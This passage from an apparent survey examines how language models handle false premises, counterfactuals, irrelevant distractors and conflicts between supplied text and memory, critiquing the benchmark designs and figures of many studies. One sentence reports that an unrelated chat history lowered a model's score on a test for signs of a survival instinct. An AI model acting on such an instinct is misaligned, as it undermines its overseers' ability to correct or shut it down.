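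In one example, the trial report entails the original statement that treatment lasts 14 days. Changing "14 days" to "2 weeks" keeps the entailment label, while changing it to "3 hours" reverses the label. Other edits reworded the statement, rewrote it as a contradiction, or added a medical definition with no bearing on the answer. The test set has 500 original statements and 5,000 edited ones.

The organisers scored the edits with two measures. Let *f*(*y*) be a system's label for the original statement and *f*(*x*) its label for the edited one, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction:

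- faithfulness = the average of |*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)| over edits that change the right label, counting only originals that the system labelled correctly;
- consistency = the average of 1 − |*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)| over edits that keep the right label.

Faithfulness is thus how often the answer changes when it should, and consistency how often it stays the same when it should. The organisers also computed an ordinary accuracy measure, F1, on the unedited statements. Four of the 25 systems show how much F1 can hide:

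| Team and model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM (Mixtral) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP (GPT-4) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| CRCL (Mixtral) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| iML (SciFive) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The last two teams tie on F1, but iML's system kept its old label after nearly three quarters of the edits that should have changed it. A high faithfulness score alone can also mislead. Most label-changing edits turn an entailed statement into a contradiction, so a system that answers "contradiction" whenever the wording is unfamiliar would score well on faithfulness and badly on consistency. Several of the better systems lean slightly in that direction.

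Few models are likely to have memorised the length of a particular trial, so errors here probably come more from poor reading than from interference from memory.

### Deductions from false premises

Longer arguments require a model to keep accepting a false premise through several steps. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, started from LogicBench, a set of 520 yes-or-no questions covering nine rules of inference. They created 160 altered problems by inserting a "not" into the premises, which reversed the correct answer. An altered premise might be, for example, that all men are immortal.

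When seven models reasoned step by step, their average accuracy was 74% on the original problems and 62% on the altered ones. GPT-4o-mini, the best on the original problems, fell from 80% to 68%. (In a separate test, irrelevant sentences hardly affected this kind of reasoning.)

However, the drop may have little to do with beliefs. The correct answer is "no" for 340 of the 520 original questions, whereas the altered set has equal numbers of each answer. A model that always answered "no" would fall from 65% to 50% accuracy, a larger drop than Hoppe and colleagues found. The added "not" may also make a problem harder, whatever its subject.

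Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. The models translated each problem into formal logic, and a theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically, worked out the answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 20 points in one notation and 12 in another. The prover doesn't use outside facts, such as whether men are mortal, and the share of formulas it could read did not fall. So the errors must have come from the translation, probably because the models mishandled the new "not".

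*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) controls for these factors better. Its dataset, CounterLogic, starts with nested categories, such as Siamese cats within cats within felines. A program turns them into sentences, half with the true order and half with the order reversed ("All cats are Siamese"), and puts the sentences into nine forms of argument. The 1,800 arguments follow the same four-way design as the penguin problem, with half of the arguments valid and half of the conclusions true.

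Across CounterLogic and five other datasets, eleven models averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, even though they were told to reason only from the premises. The chart of these results covers only valid arguments. On invalid arguments, a model that judges by whether the conclusion is true would do better when the conclusion is false, so the gap over all arguments could be smaller than 14 points.

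The form of the argument mattered more than its length. Adding steps barely changed accuracy or the gap in accuracy between arguments with true conclusions and those with false ones. That gap was small for the simplest form ("if A then B; A; therefore B") but exceeded 30 points for "A or B; not A; therefore B" and for another form that involves negation. The arguments with true conclusions contained the same negations, so negation alone can't explain the gap.

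Joishy and colleagues halved the average gap, to 7 points, by first asking the model whether the conclusion was believable and then, in a separate step, asking it to solve the problem. This also raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting both requests in one prompt did not help. The models apparently had much of the logical ability they needed, but didn't always apply it independently of whether the conclusion was believable.

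### Checking that the model understood the premise

A model can fail a problem with a false premise because it did not understand the premise. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, test for this with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the normal and altered conditions. One of their eleven tasks is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The check asks which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers "19" is still counting in base 10. If a model passes the check but then adds wrongly, the error is in the addition.

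For deduction, "Reasoning or Reciting?" took problems from FOLIO, a dataset of logical arguments in ordinary English, and rewrote the premises to violate common sense. In a separate comprehension check, the model is given the original and rewritten versions of a premise and must pick the one that is true under the stated conditions. GPT-4 usually passed such checks across the paper's eleven tasks but still did worse on the tasks themselves under the altered conditions. When a model fails a check, its score on the main task is much harder to interpret.

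Wu and colleagues also tested whether models' beliefs affected their answers to unedited FOLIO problems. They asked each model whether the premises and conclusion were true, false or uncertain, then used the replies to predict which problems it would get right. All four models did better with more true premises and worse with more false or uncertain ones. They also did better when the truth of the conclusion matched the correct label. None of this should matter to a model that reasons only from form. This is only a correlation, but clumsy editing can't be the cause because the problems were unedited.

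A model may pass a comprehension check through word association. The "In reality" versions of the vegetarian-cat sentences, where "fish" is the right word, test for this. In the larger of two sets of sentences, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3 preferred "cabbages" in 71.3% of items under the false premise and in 28.0% after "In reality". The rates for other models barely changed. RoBERTa's fell from 61.4% to 57.3%, and GPT-2's from 53.7% to 51.9%, so most of their apparent reasoning was probably a response to the word "vegetarians". On the smaller, hand-written set, even GPT-3's rate fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

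In the same study, the more strongly a model preferred "fish" with no premise, the more strongly it tended to prefer "cabbages" when the premise said that cats were vegetarians. This complicates the idea that knowledge gets in the way. Li and colleagues suggest that facts that appear often in training may also appear often in sentences beginning with "if".

Word association might also help explain why the simplest arguments in CounterLogic were so easy. In "if A then B; A; therefore B", the premises already put A and B together, and the conclusion repeats B. In "A or B; not A", the premises mention both possibilities, so a model has to use the "not" to choose between them.

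### Changing one link in a chain

In the problems so far, the premises contain everything a model needs, so it could in principle answer without recalling any facts about the world. Many real hypothetical questions also require recalled facts. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" A model has to accept that Paris is in Italy while still recalling that the tower is in Paris. The premise doesn't mention the tower, so the model must recall the tower's location to recognize that the premise is relevant.

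They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) whether one event causes another, after a sentence that did one of four things. Chance is 50%.

| The sentence | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeats a known link | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| adds a link | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
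| contradicts a known link | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does it promote the growth of cacti? | near 50% |
| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on added links to about 90% but hardly helped with contradicted links. Yamin and colleagues suspected that companies train their models to stick to known facts, so they trained small models from scratch on invented facts. These models struggled too, and extra training on hypothetical questions often made them less accurate on facts they had already learned.

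GPT-5's result for contradicted links is striking for such a strong model, but the cactus example makes it less convincing. One could reasonably answer "no" because too much rain kills cacti, even in an expanding desert. The question also lacks the "if" that tells a model to accept a false premise. A score near 50% may partly reflect disagreement about how to interpret the question.

*CRiT-QA* (July 2026) is a test that makes every link in a chain counterfactual. It criticises earlier tests for editing only one fact or question at a time, which doesn't show whether a model stays consistent across a whole chain.

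In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use true facts that a model hasn't learned instead of false premises. Their benchmark, TRACK, supplies these facts with a question that depends on them. For example, answering "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" requires identifying the prime minister, then the spouse, then the birthplace. If a model still identifies Rishi Sunak as prime minister, correcting that fact should change every later step.

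TRACK has 500 questions on Wikidata facts (WIKI), 500 on programming with current software libraries (CODE) and 500 on mathematics (MATH). Feng and colleagues split each question into the facts it requires, about four or five on average, and asked about each fact ten times. If the right answer wasn't the most common reply, they counted the fact as unknown. They then asked the full question with and without the unknown facts in the prompt. The main score, holistic pass, requires a correct answer and written reasoning that contains every required fact.

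| Model | WIKI, without → with facts | CODE | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% → 83.6% | 17.4% → 18.3% | 48.3% → 49.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% → 77.7% | 27.2% → 27.8% | 68.8% → 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

In the table, supplying facts produces very large gains on WIKI for every model except Llama. The much smaller Qwen model used the facts well, so size alone doesn't explain Llama's failure. The abstract emphasises that supplying facts can make results worse, but the declines in the table are within the margin of error.

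Declines were larger when the Qwen models did extended reasoning before answering, but these are hard to interpret. On MATH, Qwen-3 1.7B's share of correct answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%, but its written reasoning left out required facts, and its holistic pass fell from 48.3% to 7.1%.

The two parts of the score show gaps between reasoning and answers that scoring answers alone would miss. Llama-3.2 11B answered 34.0% of WIKI questions correctly with the facts supplied, but its reasoning contained all of those facts in only 13.2% of cases. A model can name the wrong president and still give the right birthplace for the president's spouse if both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. The opposite happened in CODE, where o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, included all the facts in 77.0% of cases but passed overall in only 40.6%, because some of its programs didn't work even when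 it had the right information.

In another test, the prompt also included facts meant for other questions. With the facts for 500 questions combined, Qwen-3 1.7B's score on WIKI fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. The smaller model therefore had serious trouble selecting the right fact. As in earlier studies, not every fact unknown to a model contradicts something it believes.

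### Results from 2026

The accuracy gap between true and false premises in current models depends heavily on the task, and recent studies suggest that it has nearly disappeared for some simple tasks. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changes facts in database tables and compares accuracy before and after. When the answer required only looking up a value, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model lost 1.64 points. The gap was much larger when a question required combining tables or reasoning through several steps. It was smaller in stronger models but did not disappear. In many of the answers that changed, the model's explanation had switched from the values in the table to real-world facts.

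Strong models also seem able to handle short logical arguments. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on the 256 classical syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, in ordinary words. GPT-5 judged 255 correctly but gave a wrong explanation for 16 of those. The 256 forms include every combination of "all", "no", "some" and "some are not", so many of the premises were presumably false, but the study doesn't score the syllogisms with false premises separately.

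Asking for step-by-step reasoning does not reliably correct the bias in models that show it. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to reason in steps and ignore whether the statements were realistic, but the models often made the same mistakes as when they answered directly. In one case, a model used the fact that birds aren't cows to decide whether an argument was valid.

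Open-ended questions remain harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well six leading models could work out the consequences of hypothetical changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six fell well short of a perfect score. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where the rules that determine the consequences are more stable. The scores also depend on how many of the expected consequences a model's answer includes, so they don't measure only interference from memory.

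A model that accepts every premise may miss contradictions between them. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on chains of "if A then B" rules, and most were almost perfect on chains of up to 128 steps. When some of the premises contradicted each other, the right response was to decline to answer. Models trained mainly to follow instructions almost never detected the contradiction and usually gave the answer that the chain seemed to support. Models trained for reasoning detected it more often, but not reliably.

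## Adding irrelevant details

Adding irrelevant details, or distractors, to a prompt tests whether a model uses information it should ignore. If a distractor changes the answer, the model has responded to it just because it was in the prompt. This is the opposite of overlooking a contradiction, where the model fails to use a sentence that matters.

A typical example comes from GSM-IC, the set of arithmetic problems by Shi and colleagues. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. His age doesn't affect the answer, but the added sentence is a little odd because it means he was 12 when Jessica was 4, and 14 when Claire was born. A model that works this out might reasonably be less confident in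 its answer.

### Arithmetic problems with an extra sentence

The method is older than today's language models. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that question-answering systems made many more errors when a reading passage contained an added sentence designed to distract them.

Shi and colleagues applied the idea to arithmetic, with more control over the added sentence. They added sentences to 100 school problems, using templates that varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's numbers. This produced 58,052 altered problems, and they tested models on a sample of 4,000.

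OpenAI's Codex, reasoning step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with irrelevant details added. The topic of the added sentences made the largest difference, with accuracy at 63.1% for on-topic sentences and 80.7% for off-topic ones. Mentioning a relative or neighbour lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%, and using a number similar in size to those in the problem lowered it from 74.6% to 70.2%.

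Distraction may not explain all of the fall from 95%. Shi and colleagues chose the 100 problems because at least one of their prompting methods had solved them, and the method that scored 95% on these problems solved only about 60% of a broader set. Some of the original successes may have been lucky, and any change in wording could have undone them. The gap in accuracy between on-topic and off-topic sentences is better evidence of distraction, because both kinds of sentence were added to the same problems.

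Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems no matter which sentence was added, but this result also looks worse than it is. The sample contained about 40 versions of each problem, and a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

Irrelevant details can cause different kinds of error. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence says that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompting method, Codex used the 10 in its calculation and answered $960. With another, it left out the 10 but did not account for each bar lasting two months, and answered $96. Telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

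In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added details that were harder to dismiss. Their "no-op" clauses appear to bear on the calculation but don't change the answer. For example, a problem might ask how many apples a girl picked if she picked 30 on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and five of them were bruised. The answer is still 50, but a model trained on problems that use every number may subtract the five. Performance dropped substantially in all the leading models they tested, by up to 65%. They suggest that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

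The no-op results alone don't establish this. The same models also did worse when only the numbers in a problem changed, and when the extra clauses mattered to the answer, so some of the decline could come from the problem being longer or less familiar.

Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their no-op problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026) wrote their own for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They also wrote the missing controls, in which a neutral description of the same length, with the same numbers, replaced the no-op clause. They describe these controls as less distracting. If so, the extra length and numbers can't account for the whole effect of a no-op clause. The clause's content must matter too, perhaps because it seems to call for another step in the calculation.

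### Irrelevant documents and conversations

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added whole documents instead of single sentences. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing tests of document search, reasoning, tool use and alignment, which here includes avoiding social bias. Models answer each question with no added text, with randomly chosen documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but is meant not to help answer it. The table gives average scores for four of the seven models.

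| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lee and colleagues calculated these averages as harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores and make the declines look larger than ordinary averages would. The ordinary average for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 80.2 with the question alone, 74.2 with random documents and 57.0 with hard negatives. The choice of average matters most for the smallest model in the table. The abstract's "up to 80%" drop comes from this model, but its ordinary average fell by about 45%. Much of the discrepancy comes from one test of tool use, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

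Gemini's 23-point drop is still serious, but it varied widely by task. Hard negatives reduced its score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on problems from a mathematics competition. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can ignore the extra text. When the answer is somewhere in the documents, the model has to select which ones to rely on.

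The hard negatives were probably not all irrelevant, either. For the document-search tests, Lee and colleagues used the ones that came with the original datasets, and they describe those for a set of science questions as "conflicting". A text that supports a wrong answer is a contradiction even if it is labelled a hard negative, and a model that follows it has not simply been distracted. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for the reasoning and alignment tests, and a language model then checked that they neither changed the right answer nor gave it away.

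Random documents are a cleaner test of irrelevance, and their effect on Gemini was much smaller. *Lost in the Noise* argues that random text is enough to make models misaligned, citing a test of social bias on which Gemini fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. But the paper's results table lists both drops under hard negatives. With random documents, Gemini scored 90.0 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0. Another result in the table supports the claim somewhat better. An unrelated chat history lowered Gemini's score on a test for signs of a survival instinct from 84.4 to 53.7.

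Lee and colleagues also grouped the questions by how closely the added text resembled them. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. This agrees with the effect of topic in GSM-IC. However, the groups mixed random text with hard negatives, so the most similar texts were probably also the most misleading.

### Related and unrelated rules

Logic problems allow a stricter definition of irrelevance, because a program can check whether an added rule affects the answer. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use a set of premises to judge a conclusion true, false or unknown. It then adds up to 20 distractor rules that share terms with the premises but leave the answer unchanged. For instance, one premise might be that students who have passed an exam and taken a certain course can graduate. A distractor might be that students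 who have passed the exam and joined the rowing club can graduate, in a problem with no information about who is in the club.

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.65% | 98.61% | 98.78% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.09% | 97.40% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.22% | 92.19% | 87.85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92.36% | 90.97% | 89.76% |
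| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 87.67% | 73.09% | 66.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.94% | 78.99% | 76.56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.74% | 61.98% | 50.35% |

The two best models' scores hardly changed, so a strong model can ignore related rules almost completely, at least in problems of this kind. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about 22 points without its reasoning mode and fewer than 3 with it. Reasoning doesn't always prevent a large drop, since Qwen3-32B also reasons before it answers and lost the most.

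Twenty distractor rules lengthened a problem by about 600 tokens. To test whether length alone caused the drop in accuracy, Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the original problems with 600 tokens of placeholder text labelled "Unimportant Content". Its accuracy was 75.69%, about 1 point lower than without the padding, whereas the distractor rules had lowered it by 26 points. This is good evidence that length was not the main cause, although they ran the control on only one model. The padding was also much easier to skip than 20 rules scattered among the premises, because a model has to read a rule to tell whether it is relevant.

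*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* allows a closer comparison because its irrelevant rules have the same form as the relevant ones but are about something else entirely. The core problem is a chain of four "if A then B" steps, with random strings in place of names, and the prompt also contains up to 128 rules about strings that never appear in the chain. With 128 of these rules, six of the sixteen open models made no errors and three others scored 80%. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had already dropped to 65% with 64 rules, so neither size nor training for reasoning guaranteed success.

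These rules are probably easier to ignore than the ones in *QMFOL*, where a distractor can look like the next step. With these rules, a model can find the chain by looking for the string in the question and working backwards, and no irrelevant rule will ever match.

However, the right answer to every problem in this part of the test was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would have scored perfectly. Two of the six models, Mistral Small 3.2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, may have done this, because they almost never answered "Indeterminate" when the premises contradicted each other, even though that was the correct answer. The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing, since it answered "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of the contradictory cases. With at most 20 trials per setting, a perfect score is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%.

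### Why a conflict test needs irrelevant text

In these logic and arithmetic problems, the prompt contains everything a model needs. A test of context-memory conflict depends on a remembered fact, so it matters whether irrelevant text also affects a model's use of its memory. Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), using questions whose answers each model had already shown it knew. They added one to four irrelevant passages and told the model to combine the information with its own knowledge. One question is who wrote *The Program*, with passages about the novelists Anna Todd and Cormac McCarthy. The options are Suzanne Young (the right answer), another author, and "unknown".

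On the questions from Xie's ConflictQA data, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50.4% of the time and Qwen2-7B 80.6%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did so only 6.1% of the time. GPT-4o could still recall the facts, since its rate fell to 0.5% when the prompt told it to write down what it knew before answering. It had apparently been treating the task as reading comprehension, despite the instruction to use its own knowledge. This may also explain ChatGPT's many "uncertain" replies to irrelevant passages in Xie's study.

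The models had much less trouble when the necessary fact was in the text. When irrelevant facts were added around it, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's rose slightly, and the 8-billion-parameter version's fell by about 6 points. So the larger models could find the necessary fact among irrelevant ones, but often failed to use their memory when the text didn't contain it.

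Cheng and colleagues also report that models disregarded their own scientific knowledge, tested with biological facts, in more than 60% of cases. This figure covers texts that conflict with or add to what a model knows, as well as irrelevant ones. The models did better on commonsense questions, where some reached 80% accuracy despite the irrelevant text. Irrelevant text suppressed memory less than contradictory text did.

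Even so, the effect is large enough to distort a conflict test. Suppose a model knows 100 facts and gives the memory answer to only 30 of them after reading passages that contradict them, but to 60 after reading irrelevant passages of similar length and topic. Then 40 of the 70 lost memory answers could have disappeared without any contradiction, and only the other 30 are clearly due to what the contradicting passages claimed. The memorisation ratio alone can't show this, because it doesn't include a comparison with irrelevant text.

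In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that coherent but irrelevant context made models fail questions they had answered correctly without it. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but couldn't use it in that setting. However, some answers would change even if the questions were asked again without the added context, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

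The control text also needs checking, because text that doesn't contain the answer can still help the model find it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model completing the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top choices included "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, they shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence says nothing about Argentina, but it indicates that the answer should be the name of a language. Random or unrelated text instead slightly lowered the right answer's score in most of the models tested. An experimenter who used the sentence about Russia as a control would therefore overestimate how many answers from memory survive irrelevant text, and attribute too much of the change to the contradiction.

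## Deciding which answer counts as right

An experimenter who has a model's answer from memory and a passage that contradicts it must still decide which reply to mark as right. The memorisation ratio doesn't settle this, because it doesn't record whether either answer was true. Researchers use four standards: whether the reply follows the text, whether it is true, whether it does what the user asked, or whether it reports the disagreement.

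The same reply can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gave models a passage of invented evidence that wood is magnetic, then asked which of four statements best explains why a tree branch floats on water. The passage supports "Wood is magnetic", but the true answer is "Wood is buoyant". If a model replies only "Wood is buoyant", the reply is true, but it departs from the text and doesn't mention the disagreement. The table compares this reply with two other possible ones.

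| Standard | "Magnetic" | "Buoyant" | "Magnetic according to the passage, but really buoyant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| State what is true | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Do what the task asks | Right if the user wants the passage's explanation | Right if the user wants the model's own knowledge | Right if the user wants both |
| Report the disagreement | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

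### Following the text

Following the text makes most sense when a user wants to know what a particular document says. A lawyer who asks about the notice period in a contract needs the period in that contract, even if most other contracts have a different one. If the model answers from memory, it may give a plausible but wrong number, and the lawyer would have to reread the contract to catch the error.

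Ming and colleagues therefore distinguish answers that depart from the facts from answers that depart from the supplied text. FaithEval measures the second kind of error. For its counterfactual part, a language model wrote several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong answer to each of about 1,000 school science questions. The tested model must answer "using only the information provided in the context", so it fails if it answers "buoyant" to the question about wood, even though that answer is factually correct.

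GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. When it was given the false passages, it chose the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. People who read a sample of the passages found the intended answer 95% of the time, so unclear writing can't explain much of the drop. These results are for 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest.

The drawback of this standard is that a model with a perfect score would repeat any falsehood in its prompt. *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews tests of this kind, accepts that answers should match the supplied text even when the text is inaccurate, but notes that this is hard for current models because developers train them to be factually accurate. Some items are also debatable because their explanations would fail even if the false claims in them were true. For example, magnetism would not explain why wood floats.

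In another part of FaithEval, two documents disagree, for example about the tiger's name in the novel *Life of Pi*. The right reply is "conflict", which the prompt tells the model to give if it finds more than one answer. So FaithEval rewards a model for reporting a conflict between two documents, but not one between a document and the model's own knowledge. The extra instruction also slightly lowered models' accuracy on passages with no contradiction, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

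In the remaining part, the text lacks the answer, so the right reply is "unknown". *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, uses this part and the one with conflicting documents, but not the counterfactual passages. It relates both parts to legal work, where a system should decline to answer if the case materials are incomplete and should point out contradictions between documents.

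A true answer can count against a model even when the text doesn't contradict what the model knows. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two texts, one that contains the information needed to answer it and one that doesn't. It defines a faithful model as one that answers when given the first text and abstains when given the second. If someone asks for the capital of France and supplies a passage about French cooking, "Paris" is a failure by this definition, because the model must have drawn on its memory. "Paris" is correct under the order of priority that Li, Rawat and colleagues proposed, which requires the model to answer from memory whenever the text is irrelevant.

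### Doing what the task asks

One solution is to let the user's request determine the right answer. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze argue that most earlier studies used only one task, answering questions from a passage, and so missed how much a model's behaviour depends on the task. They keep the facts the same and vary the task.

One of their questions asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model's memory answer is fishing. One passage describes residents who fish, and another describes residents who work in IT, medicine, engineering and trading. The published examples use them as follows:

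| Task | Passage supplied | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | Fishing | The sentence about fishing |
| Answer only from the passage | Fishing | Fishing |
| Ignore the passage and answer from memory | IT and other professions | Fishing |
| Combine the passage with memory | IT and other professions | Both |
| Answer from two passages | Both | Both |

If the second task had used the passage about IT, the right answer would have been IT and the other professions. In the third task, the right answer is whatever the model believed beforehand, whether or not it is true.

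As with many ConflictBank items, both passages can be true. According to them, "a significant number" of residents fish and "many" work in the other professions, but neither identifies the most common occupation. A careful reader might reasonably decline to answer from either.

Sun, Bai and Dredze also grade contradictions by plausibility, meaning how well a claim fits common knowledge and basic logic. Suppose a model believes that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage that attributes them to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, while one that attributes them to a dance party is implausible. The plausible passages come from existing collections in which each question has more than one defensible answer. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by rewriting other passages. One example in its instructions changes the date when the US Navy adopted a torpedo from the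 1890s to 1752.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, plausible contradictions changed its answers far more often than implausible ones. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

By this task's standard, GPT-5.2 failed about two thirds of the time when given a plausible contradiction. But the plausible passages supported answers that the original collections accept, so GPT-5.2 may often have switched from one defensible answer to another. The two kinds of passage also had different authors, so the comparison may not completely isolate the effect of plausibility.

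The same change in behaviour can also count as an improvement on one task and a failure on another. When Sun, Bai and Dredze added an explanation to the plausible passages, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model followed the passages more often. Its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% when the task was to answer from the passage, but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% when the task was to answer from memory. Researchers who used only one of these tasks would have concluded either that explanations help or that they hurt.

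### When the grader has its own beliefs

Many tests use a language model to judge whether a free-text reply matches the reference answer. The grader must also follow a supplied text, so its own knowledge can interfere.

One passage in *Task Matters* recommends treating a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question is whether a toothache can be treated without a dentist, and the reference answer is "Yes". The tested model repeated the passage's dangerous remedies and its claim that most tooth pain can be treated at home. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the reply incorrect because the advice was harmful, although its job was only to compare the reply with the reference answer.

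To see how common this was, two people and GPT-4o each marked 50 replies. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. Fifty replies are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the disagreements the researchers examined included cases in which GPT-4o had favoured its own knowledge. They switched to multiple-choice questions for their main results.

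They suggest that stronger models may be even more biased as graders, partly because GPT-5.2 did so badly when it had to rely on memory. That result suggests the opposite, since GPT-5.2 was following the passage too readily. A better reason for concern is that when GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with ones it agreed with. They did not test GPT-5.2 as a grader.

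Even an unbiased grader needs rules for replies that give two answers. The grading instructions in *Task Matters* include a question about the age of the world's oldest living person, with 115 and 117 as the accepted answers. Under these instructions, a reply is correct if it attributes each age to a different source, partially correct if it gives both but prefers one, and incorrect if it says the person is both ages at once.

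In another example, the reference contains a single answer, 194, for the number of countries in the United Nations. A reply that reports 193 from one text and 194 from another is marked incorrect for including an extra answer, even though 193 is the true figure. When the reference lists both figures, a model that correctly chooses 193 gets less credit than one that doesn't choose between them.

### Stating what is true

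Most people who ask a search engine a question want a true answer, whatever the retrieved pages contain. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers matched retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article, so both would pass a test of whether a model follows the text. Pham Van and Tran (2026) use this example in *Don't Pick a Winner* to argue that tests should score answers against the real world.

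Their benchmark, GRACE, supplies facts from Wikidata as the context. (It is unrelated to *GRACE* (2026), which checks each step of a model's reasoning against supplied texts.) Every question comes with four versions of the context. The first contains the right answer, the second leaves out a fact needed to reach it, the third replaces the right answer with a wrong one, and the fourth contains both. Because the question and the model's closed-book answer stay the same, any difference in the score comes from the context.

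A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining to answer scores 0. The total per 100 questions is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. This is positive only if *q* is above one half, so the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

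The even penalty does not suit every test. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering raises the expected score only when *q* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). With a penalty of 4 points, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. A medical test might need such a penalty, which would make a cautious model look much better.

### Why a fixed rule scores along a straight line

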